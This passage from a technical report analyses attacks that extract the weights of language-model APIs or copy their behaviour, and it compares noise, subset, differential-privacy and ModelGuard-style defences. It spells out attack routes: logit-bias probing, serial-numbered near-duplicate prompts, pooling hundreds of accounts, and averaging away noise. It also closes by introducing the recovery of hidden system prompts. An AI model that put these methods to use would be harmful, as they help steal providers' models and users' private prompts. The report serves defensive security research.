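The last two rows use the range estimated earlier from Boyle and colleagues' tests. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because errors from missing values aren't Gaussian and the threshold assumes few signal directions. However, the threshold grows with (V/K)², as Gonen and colleagues' bound requires. When all directions are equally strong, it also grows with h² · V, which matches Cao and colleagues' result apart from the logarithm.

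Showing a uniformly random subset of tokens, fixed for each prompt, could therefore hide the model's exact width well, at least from this attack. By a similar estimate, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 raised the attack's cost only to between $6,000 and $100,000. But even with the subset, an attacker would be able to see the strongest directions after a few thousand prompts.

Better algorithms might need fewer prompts. *One-Sided Matrix Completion from Ultra-Sparse Samples* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the pair method to any fixed average number of entries per row. The extended method averages each pair's products over only the rows in which both entries appear, which gives an unbiased estimate, and then fills in the missing pairs. On Amazon reviews, where about one entry in ten million is known, this reduced the error in the covariance-like matrix by 59% compared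 with existing methods. However, the paper's guarantee is uninformative at h = 4,096, because the number of rows it requires grows with the fifth power of the rank. The algorithm also takes the rank as an input, so an attacker looking for h would have to try different values.

### Ways around a fixed subset

The pair method assumes that the attacker can only send unrelated prompts and read the answers. An API that accepts logit bias gives the attacker a much cheaper option. Raising one token's logit lowers the logprobs of all the others, so any visible token can reveal the probability of a hidden one. In the table at the start of the report, adding 3 to Rome's logit lowered Paris's logprob from −0.41 to −1.41. An attacker who saw only Paris could calculate Rome's original probability as

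(e^1.00 − 1) / (e^3 − 1) = 1.72 / 19.09 = 0.09

Carlini and colleagues used this method to attack an API that shows only the top token and allows only biases of 0 and −1. It needed one query per logit and was accurate to about 6 bits, compared with 23 bits for their top-5 attack. Against a fixed subset, measuring 4,100 tokens for each of 4,100 prompts would take about 17 million queries, although the lower accuracy might require repeats or larger biases. Making the subset depend on the bias as well would fail in the same way as making prompt-fixed noise depend on it. Fixed subsets therefore make sense only on an API without logit bias.

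Near-duplicate prompts also get around the restriction. If the attacker starts each copy of a prompt with a different serial number, each copy reveals its own random 20 tokens, and 16,600 copies cover nearly the whole vocabulary. The scores come from slightly different hidden states, so the vector assembled from them contains errors. If these errors behave like independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold formula gives an estimate of roughly 70 million to 360 million queries to find the width of a model like Mistral-7B, instead of hundreds of billions.

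A provider might instead give each account its own 20 tokens and show the same ones for every prompt. One account could then never find more than 20 dimensions, however many queries it sent. But 225 accounts would together see about 4,200 different tokens, and the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported used about 24,000 accounts. If all 225 sent the same 4,200 prompts, they could assemble a logit matrix with no gaps from under a million queries, far fewer than with any of the other subsets.

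## What would a differential-privacy budget guarantee?

Every estimate so far is for a particular attack, and a better attack might need fewer queries. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from a set of answers, whatever method they use. To get this limit, a provider must define exactly what it wants to hide. Most published work protects individual training records, which can stay hidden even when the model's weights are fully exposed.

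### How the budget works

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in a single record, such as one patient's file. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*, use the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours X and X′ and every set S of possible outputs,

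Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose δ is 0, ε is 1, and an attacker starts out thinking that X and X′ are equally likely. The attacker can never become more than 73% sure which of the two the provider used. A larger ε allows more certainty, and a δ above 0 allows rare outputs that break the limit.

The noise a provider needs depends on the sensitivity Δ, the largest straight-line distance between the answers for any two neighbours. The Gaussian mechanism adds Gaussian noise with

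σ ≥ Δ · √(2 · ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

which is valid for ε below 1. With Δ = 1, σ = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶, one answer uses up an ε of about 0.53.

Further answers give the attacker more evidence, and the rules for adding up the cost are known as composition. For Gaussian noise the sum is simple. The privacy loss is the logarithm of how much more likely the observed answers are under one neighbour than under the other. In the worst case, after k queries, it has a normal distribution with mean kΔ²/(2σ²) and variance kΔ²/σ². It therefore exceeds the following value with probability at most δ:

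ε = kΔ²/(2σ²) + (Δ/σ) · √(2k · ln(1/δ))

The table applies this formula to the same example. The last column gives the highest accuracy anyone could achieve in telling two equally likely neighbours apart.

| Queries | ε | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 52% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 56% |
| 100 | 5.8 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 22 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 103 | nearly 100% |

Adding the ε of each query is also valid but gives a much looser limit of 530 after a thousand queries. Even the tighter figure of 22 guarantees almost nothing, because it lets the odds shift by a factor of more than two billion. To keep ε at 1.7 over a thousand queries, the provider would have to raise σ to 100, since the noise must grow with the square root of the number of queries.

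### Private training data, exposed weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, explained why this kind of privacy doesn't prevent extraction. One of their targets was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of d input features plus a constant into a probability. An attacker can convert each reported probability back into the weighted sum, which gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns. About d + 1 queries therefore reveal the whole model. On Amazon's service, 650 queries were enough to copy a model trained on images of digits.

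They then imagined a training procedure that discards the data and sets every weight to zero. This procedure is perfectly private, because changing a record doesn't change its output, yet the same equations still recover all the weights. Similarly, the 2024 attack would work unchanged on a language model trained with differential privacy, because the model's logits would still lie in an h-dimensional subspace.

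*Information Laundering for Model Privacy* (2020) also distinguishes data privacy, which hides individual values, from model privacy, which protects one finished model. Tramèr and colleagues suggested applying differential privacy to the parameters instead, so that no query could distinguish a model from its close neighbours. They left open how this would work and what budget it would need.

Ye, Shen and colleagues (2022) come close to that idea in *One Parameter Defense*, where they define a prediction interface as private with respect to a model if the whole exchange of queries and answers satisfies differential privacy. However, the definition doesn't specify which models count as neighbours, and the defence targets attacks on training records and inputs. The defence also keeps the scores in their original order to preserve accuracy. If two neighbouring models ranked two classes differently,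 an answer that always kept the true order would reveal with certainty which model produced it, so no finite ε could hold for those two models.

### What hiding the model would take

A provider could begin with the output layer alone. Two output matrices W and W′ could count as neighbours if the operator norm of their difference is at most r. For the same hidden state g, their logit vectors then differ by at most r times the length of g. Many models rescale g to a length of about √h, which is 64 for h = 4,096, so a sensitivity of 1 corresponds to r = 1/64.

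This neighbourhood is very small. If W and W′ differ by independent random amounts in every weight and V = 32,000, the norm of the difference is about 243 times the typical difference per weight, so the neighbourhood covers differences of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per weight. The attack by Carlini and colleagues recovered ada's weights with an error of 5 × 10⁻⁴, about eight times larger. If the weights are of similar size, the provider would need σ ≈ 78 instead of 10 to get the ε values in the table for differences that large. In the tests on Mistral-7B, Gaussian noise with σ = 1 on half the tokens already lowered the MMLU score by four points.

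Differential privacy is a much harder standard for a defence to meet than preventing extraction, though. The defence has to stop an attacker who already has two candidate models from telling which one is answering, while a real extractor has to find 131 million unknown weights. With σ = 1 and a sensitivity of 1, 160,000 prompts give an ε of about 82,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. Yet by the earlier estimate, an attacker with that many prompts would still not have found Mistral-7B's hidden dimension. A huge ε therefore means only that the accounting can't rule out an attack, not that one exists.

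The calculation also assumes that both models produce the same hidden state. If neighbouring models may differ in deeper layers, a small change in the weights can alter the hidden state in ways that are hard to bound. The provider can still impose a bound by clipping each reported number to a fixed range. If twenty logprobs are clipped to between −10 and 0, the Euclidean distance between any two models' outputs is at most 10√20, or about 45. Matching the table would then take σ ≈ 450.

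If the guarantee covers every pair of models, the scores from a good model would look almost the same as those from a random one, so honest users couldn't learn much from them either. A useful guarantee has to hide small differences between models while revealing large ones, and the provider has to choose which differences count as small.

Adding noise to the reported scores would leave two other leaks. The choice of tokens in a top-K list depends on the model, so protecting it, perhaps with the Gumbel selection described earlier, would need its own share of the budget. The generated text also depends on the model. If neighbouring models' logits differ by at most a, the probability of any sampled token differs by at most a factor of e^(2a). With a = 0.01, each token uses up to 0.02 of the budget, which adds up to as much as 10 for a 500-token answer.

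### When the allowance runs out

An API that has used up its budget can still repeat old answers, because they give the attacker no new information. For the same reason, only distinct prompts would count towards the budget under prompt-fixed noise, as long as the attacker doesn't learn the key. If the API keeps giving new answers that depend on the secret, the total ε keeps rising and the promised limit no longer holds.

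A single budget shared by all customers would run out almost at once. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo took up to 40 million queries, and honest customers could easily send that many between them. To keep ε at 1.7 over 40 million queries, with a sensitivity of 1, the provider would need noise with σ = 20,000. An attacker could also use up the shared budget to cut off everyone else.

Separate budgets for each account avoid that problem but weaken the guarantee. Suppose the API allows ten queries per account, which gives ε ≈ 1.7 in the example. Attackers who pool a hundred accounts can then make a thousand queries and reach ε ≈ 22. The limit of 1.7 holds only for people who control one account and share nothing. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) describes the same dilemma for defences that monitor queries. Because users may collude, the provider has to count all their queries together,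 which causes false alarms and shuts the service down early.

### A private decision boundary

Zheng and colleagues designed a defence that was meant to avoid this limit on queries. Their boundary differentially private layer (BDPL) protects classifiers that answer only yes or no. Extraction attacks on such models often search for the decision boundary, where the answer changes, so BDPL randomises only the answers near it:

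1. If the API has seen the query before, it returns the stored answer.
2. Otherwise, it moves each input feature up and down by a fixed distance and checks whether the model's answer changes.
3. If none of these moves changes the answer, the API returns the true label.
4. If one does, the query is close to the boundary. The API keeps the true label with the probability below and flips it otherwise, then stores the result.

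Pr(keep) = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

At ε = 0.01 the API keeps the true label 53.5% of the time. This ε limits how confidently an attacker can judge from two answers whether their true labels match. Under the ordinary definition of differential privacy, randomising one label this way has an ε of about 0.14.

Zheng and colleagues tested BDPL with logistic regression and a small neural network on two datasets, one on whether mushrooms are poisonous and one on whether people earn over $50,000. For inputs near the boundary, BDPL lowered the extraction rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the copy agrees with the original, by up to 12%. In three of the four cases, more than 80% of the answers were still correct after 20,000 queries. Randomly flipping labels everywhere did 5% to 7% worse than BDPL when the two defences had the same overall extraction rate.

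The size of the protected zone affected the extraction rate more than the privacy budget did. Widening the zone from 1/64 to 1/8 lowered the rate by up to 12%, while cutting the budget ε from 0.64 to 0.01 lowered it by at most 4%.

The paper states that attackers can't locate the boundary within the zone however many queries they send. But the proof covers only pairs of answers, and different queries get independent flips. If an attacker sends 1,800 slightly different inputs with the same true label, the share of correct answers should be 53.5%, which is three standard deviations above one half, so a majority vote would nearly always give the right label. As with prompt-fixed noise, storing answers stops an attacker from averaging over exact repeats of a query, but not over slightly different queries.

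Later results also suggest that the protection weakens as the number of queries grows. Li and colleagues attacked logistic regression models behind BDPL by repeating queries and averaging the answers. On three datasets, the extraction rate was between 0.61 and 0.67 with 1,000 queries and reached 0.88 on all three with 20,000. However, BDPL stores its answers, so exact repeats should return the same label each time and leave nothing to average. Li and colleagues may have attacked a version that did not store answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, also point out that the extraction rate in the original BDPL experiments came close to 90% with many queries.

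In *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, Xian, Hong and Ding (2022) compare the accuracy of honest users' answers with that of the attacker's copy in the BDPL experiments. With 1,000 queries, accuracy was about 90% for users and 62% for the attacker. By 20,000 queries, both were moving towards 80%. They also prove that, under certain conditions, replacing the labels in a zone with fair coin flips lowers users' and attackers' accuracy by the same amount. The proof requires a flip probability of exactly one half, but BDPL's formula gives 46.5% at ε = 0.01, and a patient attacker can exploit the small remaining bias.

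BDPL doesn't transfer easily to language models. It needs two extra model runs per input feature, or 226 for the mushroom data. It also assumes one boundary between two answers, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

### Budgets that shrink as information leaks

Li and colleagues attributed the success of averaging to the constant privacy budget, which gives every answer noise of the same size. Their defence for regression models puts queries into random groups and gives each group an unpredictable budget. Varying the size of the noise would not be enough by itself to prevent averaging, because unequal noise still averages out if the draws are independent with mean zero.

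Yan and colleagues instead reduce the budget as the attacker learns more. A monitor compares each query and answer with the training data, subtracts what earlier queries had already revealed, and adds the rest to a running total L. The next query then receives

ε(next) = √(p · (L_max − L))

where L_max is the most leakage the provider will accept and p is a constant set by the total budget. With L_max = 10 and a total budget of 20/3, the first query gets an ε of 1. At L = 5 the allowance is 0.71, at L = 9 it is 0.32, and at L = 10 it is zero. Applied to BDPL, this raises the flip probability to one half as the allowance disappears. The system stops answering once the total budget is used up.

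In tests on four small datasets, this kept the extracted model's accuracy between 50% and 60%. Against BDPL with a fixed budget, the same attack produced models with over 80% accuracy. The protected service's own accuracy was between about 84% and 96%, depending on the budget. The monitor also detected attacks earlier than an older method. On a spam filter with the alarm threshold set at 60% extraction, it raised the alarm when actual extraction had reached 70%, compared with 90% for the older method.

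Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their defence mainly slows the attacker down and works less well for models with many input dimensions. They leave collusion to future work. Two further problems would arise with a language model. Comparing every query with the training data would take a great deal of computation when that data is a large part of the internet. The noise level also depends on the training data, so it can reveal something about that data, and a strict privacy calculation would have to count this leakage.

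### Private next-token prediction

For language models, researchers have mostly used privacy budgets to protect the text a company uses to fine-tune a model. *Submix* (2022) divides the private text into parts, splits each part in half, and trains a model on each half. If the two models give similar predictions, they probably haven't memorised anything relevant to the prompt. The system averages their predictions and mixes in those of a public model that wasn't trained on the private text.

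Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram developed this approach into PMixED in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024). They fine-tune several models on separate parts of the private data. For each prompt, they pull every model's probabilities towards those of a public model, average the results, and sample one token. The randomness of sampling provides the privacy, so they don't need to add noise.

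Suppose the public model gives Paris a probability of 0.5, and one private model gives it 0.9 because of a single record. Mixing a quarter of the private prediction with three quarters of the public one gives 0.6. If seven other private models give 0.5, the average of the eight mixed predictions is 0.5125. Without the record it would be 0.5, so a sampled token has a privacy loss of at most about 0.025.

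At ε = 8, PMixED predicted text better than DP-SGD, the usual way to train a model with differential privacy. But PMixED requires the number of queries to be set in advance, and that number is hard to estimate. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) presents a successor, AdaPMixED, that relaxes this requirement. AdaPMixED uses a noisy test to screen out queries that might use too much of the budget, and it counts less privacy loss when the private and public models agree.

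*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that a public model predicted the next token correctly 24.4% of the time, and that fine-tuning without privacy raised this to 31.0%. Training on the private text therefore added at most 6.6 percentage points, and any privacy measure gives up some of that gain. PMixED could reach at most 30.2% even without privacy, because each of its models is trained on only part of the data. With 80 models and 2,048 articles, each model would get about 26.

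The paper compares the methods at ε ≈ 1, where an attacker can correctly tell whether a record was in the training data at most 73% of the time. At that level, PMixED's private models had an average weight of only 15% to 33% in the mixture, though tuning raised this to 75%. The total budget is fixed, so a service that has to generate more tokens can use less of it on each.

None of these budgets covers the weights. PMixED's guarantee applies to sampled tokens, so an API that also returned exact logprobs from the mixture would break it. Averaging the probabilities of several models disturbs the low-rank pattern, because the logarithm of an average isn't a linear function of the hidden states. That might hinder an attack on the output layer, but ε doesn't measure how much.

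### Hidden records can still be extractable

Even for training data, a small ε doesn't always prevent extraction. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) studies attackers who try to make an API reproduce protected text word for word. Differential privacy limits how much a record can change the probability of an output, but the attacker's success depends on the probability itself, which may be high even without that record.

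Let p₀ be the chance of producing a passage without using the trained model. Liu and colleagues use an earlier result that limits the chance with the model to

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

If we ignore δ, even a strict ε of 0.1 allows the model to reproduce a famous passage 52.5% of the time when p₀ = 0.5. For a random secret with a p₀ of one in a million, even a loose ε of 8 keeps the chance below 0.3%. Differential privacy can therefore protect a rare secret well but do almost nothing for a well-known copyrighted text. An attacker may also be able to tell that a record was in the training data even though the model would almost never reproduce it.

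Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails, a public collection of company messages, with several privacy budgets. Differential privacy reduced the share of extractable passages, but lowering ε brought little further improvement, especially for passages of ten tokens. They also tested instruction tuning combined with training that discourages verbatim copying on Llama-3.1-8B. The share of book passages that an attacker could extract within about four billion expected queries fell from 20% to 0.4%.

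They propose measuring this risk by the number of queries. An API is (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to obtain any protected passage of l tokens. A similar definition for the output layer would state how many queries an attacker needs to recover W to a given accuracy. That would answer a provider's question more directly than ε does, but it would need a proof that covers every possible attack on W.

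## Do noisy scores stop someone from training a copy?

A defence that hides the output layer may do little to prevent copying, because a surrogate can learn from the scores without it. Wang and colleagues, who designed the Caliber defence, write the quantity that an attacker minimises in knowledge distillation, summed over all inputs, as

KL( softmax(z/T) ‖ softmax(ẑ/T) )

Here KL is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, z is the original model's logits and ẑ is the surrogate's. T is a temperature above 1, which makes the less likely answers count for more. With T = 2, the probabilities of Paris, Lyon and Rome in the toy example change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

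How much a surrogate gains from full scores over the top answer alone depends on the task and the queries. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) copied four image classifiers by sending each one 50,000 general photographs. The copy of a classifier for 200 bird species reached 71.3% accuracy with full scores but only 49.1% with the top labels. For a classifier with ten classes, the figures were 87.3% and 83.5%. Most of the photographs sent to the bird classifier didn't show birds. When the photograph is of a car, the name of a bird species gives the copy little information, while the full scores show which features of the picture the classifier responds to.

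When the attacker's inputs resemble the original training data, labels can be enough to train a copy. In an image experiment by Wang and colleagues, a copy of an undefended model reached 60.5% accuracy whether it learned from full scores or from labels alone.

### How Caliber chooses the noise

Caliber adds noise only for accounts the provider has flagged as suspicious. The provider decides how accurate the answers to those accounts should be, and Caliber calculates how much noise that requires.

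The same σ affects some models more than others. Wang and colleagues needed σ = 2.50 to reduce one image classifier to 50% accuracy and σ = 3.07 for a similar one. Caliber's noise measure, v = σ²/S², therefore accounts for S, the median gap between a model's top two logits. This gap matters because the runner-up is usually the first answer to overtake the correct one.

They prove that the chance of the top answer staying on top falls steadily as σ grows, until every answer is equally likely. In the toy example, Paris stays on top about 73% of the time with σ = 1. Accuracy is harder to predict, because noise sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. Wang and colleagues therefore fit a curve to measured accuracy. They first rescale accuracy so that 1 means the original level and 0 means guessing:

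Ã = (A − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

The curve is then

Ã(v) = c + (1 − c) / [1 + (v/v₅₀)^p]

where c is a small floor, v₅₀ is the noise at which accuracy has fallen halfway to that floor, and p sets how steep the fall is. Solving for v gives the noise for any target above the floor:

v = v₅₀ · [(1 − Ã) / (Ã − c)]^(1/p)

The standard deviation is then σ = S√v. Suppose a model answers 72% of four-option questions correctly and the provider wants 54%. Guessing gives 25%, so the target is Ã = (54 − 25)/(72 − 25) = 29/47, or about 0.62. If the fitted curve had c = 0 and p = 2, the provider would set v to 0.79 times v₅₀.

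With a separate curve for each model, the measured MMLU accuracy of eight language models was off by 1.4% of the target on average and 3.4% at worst. A provider can also share one curve between models and measure only S for a new one, but this is less precise. The average error was 8.2% for language models left out of the fit, and between 11% and 13% for the Qwen models. At a target of 54%, an 8.2% error is about 4 percentage points.

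### What the copies learned from noisy scores

Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher, the model to be copied. The attacker sent it 12,042 MMLU questions and received a score for each answer option, but not the correct answers. The attacker then trained three smaller Qwen2.5 models on these scores. The table shows their accuracy on 2,000 other questions. The last three columns give the results with enough noise to reduce the teacher to 95%, 85% or 75% of its original accuracy.

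| Model | Before copying | No noise | 95% | 85% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 7B | | 72.0 | 68.2 | 61.2 | 53.1 |
| Student, 0.5B | 44.1 | 51.1 | 48.9 | 48.3 | 46.4 |
| Student, 1.5B | 59.0 | 62.1 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 58.6 |
| Student, 3B | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 65.7 | 62.9 |

Without noise, copying raised the accuracy of the smallest, middle and largest students by 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 points, respectively. In the same order, the gains were 4.8, 2.7 and 3.7 points at the 95% setting, and 4.2, 1.0 and 1.5 points at 85%. At 75%, the smallest student still gained 2.3 points, but the other two lost 0.4 and 1.3 points.

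These differences are small for a test of 2,000 questions, where chance alone can shift a score by about a point. Wang and colleagues consider the overall drop from no noise to the 75% setting reliable, at about three standard errors, but treat the smaller steps only as a trend. They haven't measured how much the results vary between training runs.

The two larger students learned nothing from the noisy teacher at the 75% setting, which isn't surprising because they were already more accurate than it was. The smallest student began well below the noisy teacher and improved. At the 85% setting, even the 3B student gained from a teacher less accurate than itself, presumably because some of the teacher's errors cancelled across questions. Noise may therefore be least effective against an attacker who starts with a weak model.

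The experiment covers only multiple-choice scores. Wang and colleagues leave free-form text, where errors could build up from one token to the next, for future work.

### Image classifiers and repeated queries

The image experiment gives a clearer result because the copies started untrained. The teacher, a ResNet-110 network, had learned from 25,000 images in the CIFAR-100 collection, and the attacker sent it another 25,000. At the 75% setting, the teacher's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 47.2%. The three copies fell from around 60% to between 49.3% and 51.5%, so they were slightly more accurate than the answers they had learned from. Training removed roughly 40% of the accuracy loss, even though the attacker had sent each image only once.

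Repeating the queries cancelled most of the rest. The next table is from a separate run at the 75% setting, where a copy trained without noise reached 60.5%.

| Queries per image | Total queries | Noise left after averaging | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | σ | 50.0% |
| 2 | 50,000 | 0.71σ | 54.3% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 0.50σ | 56.9% |
| 8 | 200,000 | 0.35σ | 59.2% |
| 16 | 400,000 | 0.25σ | 60.4% |

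When the noise was fixed for each image, 16 repeats gave a copy with 50.3% accuracy, no better than a single query.

Wang and colleagues also tested an API that returned only labels, but chose them from the noisy logits. The teacher's labels were about 47% accurate, and a copy trained with one query per image reached 44.9% accuracy. Taking a majority vote over 64 repeated queries per image raised the labels' accuracy to 63.1% and the copy's to 56.0%.

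By contrast, a copy trained on exact labels alone reached 60.5% accuracy. In this experiment, noise therefore protected the model mainly by making its top answer wrong, and blurring only the other scores would have achieved little. This is a problem for report-only noise on a language model, because an attacker could ignore the noisy logprobs and train on the unaltered text.

None of these figures is a guaranteed minimum cost for the attacker, because Caliber's proven bound doesn't extend to copying a whole model.

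### Earlier tests on BERT

Older experiments on text classifiers were less encouraging. In *Killing One Bird with Two Stones*, Chen, He and colleagues (2021) copied classifiers that sorted news articles and blog posts by topic and Trustpilot reviews by sentiment. The classifiers were built on BERT, a language model that many companies adapted for such tasks at the time. The attacker also started from BERT and queried the classifiers with text from other sources. As a defence, Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the reported probabilities and rescaled them to sum to 1.

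Moderate noise had little effect. The table shows accuracies, in percent, for the strongest noise tested and for copies trained on exact labels.

| Task | Original, no noise | Original, strong noise | Copy, no noise | Copy, strong noise | Copy, exact labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 80.0 | 65.1 | 72.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Blog topics | 97.1 | 62.2 | 88.2 | 81.8 | 85.6 |
| Review sentiment | 85.5 | 63.2 | 85.3 | 83.9 | 84.6 |

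Strong noise lowered the original model's accuracy by 15 to 35 points but the copies' accuracy by only 1.5 to 6.4, so every copy was more accurate than the defended API.

Caliber's results follow the same pattern. At its 75% setting, the Qwen teacher lost 18.9 points to the noise, while the students scored only 3.5 to 4.9 points lower than they did without it. The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they make different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compare the copy with the defended model, which makes sense if every customer receives the noise, whereas Wang and colleagues compare each student with its own accuracy before the attack, which makes sense if only suspected copiers do. Even by Wang and colleagues' standard, the BERT copies would probably count as successes, because BERT can't classify anything until it learns the task, and the copies stayed accurate. The tasks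 also had few classes, which probably helped the errors cancel.

*Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reported the same noise results and tested other defences. One of these, MostLeast, is deterministic. It gives the most likely class a probability just above 0.5, the least likely class one just below 0.5, and every other class zero. This never changes the top answer, but the accuracy of the copies fell to 48.0%, 48.3% and 39.4%.

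However, an attacker who recognises this pattern can discard the scores and keep the top label. This would give 69.1%, 85.6% and 84.6%, as shown in the last column of the table. A defence that stops a simple attacker may therefore fail against one who knows how it works.

### ModelGuard and attackers who know the defence

Tang and colleagues tested against an attacker who knows the defence, can run it on their own scores, and can send unlimited queries. The study leaves out random noise because such an attacker could average it away.

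ModelGuard searches for the change to the scores that most hinders training a copy but that honest users can still tolerate. The top label must stay the same, the scores must still be valid probabilities, and the absolute changes must add up to no more than a chosen limit. The largest possible total is 2, and the main tests used a limit of 1.

The first version, ModelGuard-W, assumes that the attacker trains directly on the altered scores. It uses linear programming to find the change that misleads such an attacker most. The second, ModelGuard-S, assumes that the attacker will try to reconstruct the original scores, so it gives many different inputs the same answer:

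1. The API computes the true scores and looks through a list of stored score vectors with the same top label.
2. If one or more are within the limit, it returns the first of them on the list.
3. If none is close enough, it adds the true scores to the end of the list and returns them unchanged.

Returning the first match instead of the closest ensures that a repeated query always gets the same answer, even after the list has grown. If the answer changed, it would reveal that the true scores lay near the border between two stored vectors.

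Tang and colleagues prove a limit on how well anyone can undo such changes. If h is the average uncertainty left in each true score once the attacker has seen the altered ones, measured as entropy, the mean squared error per score is at least

e^(2h) / (2πe)

The best reconstruction method averages all the true score vectors that could have produced the answer. Tang and colleagues approximated this with a large lookup table and also tried several other attacks. The next table gives the resulting copies' accuracy in percent. "Simple" means training directly on the altered scores, and "best" is the most successful attack they tried.

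| Images | No defence, best | ModelGuard-W, simple | ModelGuard-W, best | ModelGuard-S, best | Labels only, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.0 | 56.0 | 80.8 | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 71.3 | 32.1 | 67.7 | 55.6 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0 | 53.1 | 62.5 | 59.7 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9 | 75.1 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 86.2 |

ModelGuard-W looks much stronger than ModelGuard-S until the attacker adapts, but then it loses most of its protection. ModelGuard-S is less affected by adaptation, but it protects the model only about as well as returning no scores. This is probably close to the best any defence can do without changing the top answer, because an attacker can always ignore the scores and train on the labels.

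Tang and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Evidence from recent language models is scarce and mostly indirect. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied language models that grade other models' answers. In one test, they retrained the attacked model's output layer to keep its task performance while making its probabilities as different as possible from those of a stand-in student. One copy's accuracy at assigning scores fell only from 49.9% to 49.8%, and another's from 36.2% to 36.0%. Accuracy at ranking several answers fell slightly more, by 0.7 and 1.5 points.

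The attack used only the grades the model returned, not its logits. This shows that changing a model's probabilities may achieve little if the attacker can learn from the answers alone. The result doesn't show how well adding noise to logprobs would work against an attacker who needs them.

### Can logit queries reveal a whole language model?

All these copies came from ordinary training, which isn't guaranteed to succeed. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) describes an algorithm with such a guarantee. The algorithm relies on a broader version of the pattern that exposes the output layer.

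A model has low logit rank if a particular table of its logits has a small rank, d. The table has one row for every possible opening text and one column for every pairing of a continuation with a candidate next token. Each entry is that token's logit after the opening and the continuation, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. The output layer limits the rank of the columns for any single continuation to the hidden dimension h, but it doesn't limit the rank of the whole table, because each new continuation could add new directions. If the whole table has rank d, the logits that follow any opening are a weighted sum of those that follow d reference openings.

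Real models have this property only approximately. Golowich and colleagues took 4,000 openings and 4,000 continuations, each up to 20 tokens long, and measured how well tables of rank 5 to 500 could match the logits of the open model OLMo2-1b. The average error fell roughly as d^(−0.1), where d is the rank, so halving the error would take about 1,000 times the rank. The error stayed about the same in tables with a half or a quarter of the entries, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to the chosen sample.

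The algorithm builds its copy in the following way:

1. It collects reference openings of each length and a short list of test continuations.
2. It samples text from the model and uses linear programming to express the logits at each step as a weighted sum of those for the reference openings. It limits the size of the weights so that errors don't multiply with every token.
3. It checks the predicted logits against the model's real ones on other continuations.
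4. If a prediction is wrong, it adds that continuation to the list and starts again. Because the rank is low, this can happen only about d times for each position in the text, apart from logarithmic factors.
5. Once the predictions pass, it can generate text without querying the model again.

Access to logits matters for this guarantee. Even a model with a logit rank of 2 can contain a problem, known as noisy parities, that researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm can learn from random samples of text. With logits for prompts of the attacker's choice, the number of queries grows only as a polynomial:

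T¹³ · d⁴ · V / ε⁴

Here T is the length of the text, V is the vocabulary size, and ε is the maximum allowed difference between the probabilities that the copy and the original give to any set of texts. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For 20 tokens, a rank of 500, a vocabulary of 32,000 and ε = 0.1, it gives about 10³⁶ queries, which is too many for the guarantee to be of practical use to an attacker. The algorithm may need far fewer queries in practice. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and obtained a copy of rank 4,000 that wrote readable but clumsy sentences.

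The guarantee tolerates very little error in the logits. Ignoring constants and logarithms again, the error in each answer can be at most about

ε / (T³ · d^(3/2))

For the same example, this is about 10⁻⁹. Even the rounding in the 16-bit logits that Zhang, Rando and colleagues found in GPT-4o is far larger. If an API added fresh noise with σ = 1 to each response, an attacker would have to repeat each query about 10¹⁸ times to average the noise down to 10⁻⁹. If the noise were fixed for each prompt, repeating the same query would not reduce it at all.

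The theorem also requires the model to be very close to low rank. Its gap from low rank must shrink at least as fast as 1/d raised to some large power, but the measured exponent was only about 0.1. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. They show that the accuracy must improve as the text gets longer and the vocabulary grows, but it is less clear whether every part of the requirement is necessary.

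Noise therefore breaks the conditions of the proof, but it may not stop the algorithm. Low logit rank could even help an attacker clean up noisy answers, because fitting a low-rank table to many of them should remove much of the noise. Golowich and colleagues don't test this, and their theorem gives no estimate of how many noisy answers an attacker would need.

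## Do noisy scores protect hidden prompts and private data?

Training a copy of a model spreads the noise over thousands of prompts, but when an attacker tries to recover a hidden prompt, all the evidence concerns one piece of text. Researchers call this language model inversion, which means working backwards from a model's outputs to the text that came before them. The target might be an application's hidden instructions (its system prompt) or another person's private message.

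### How earlier text leaves a trace in the scores

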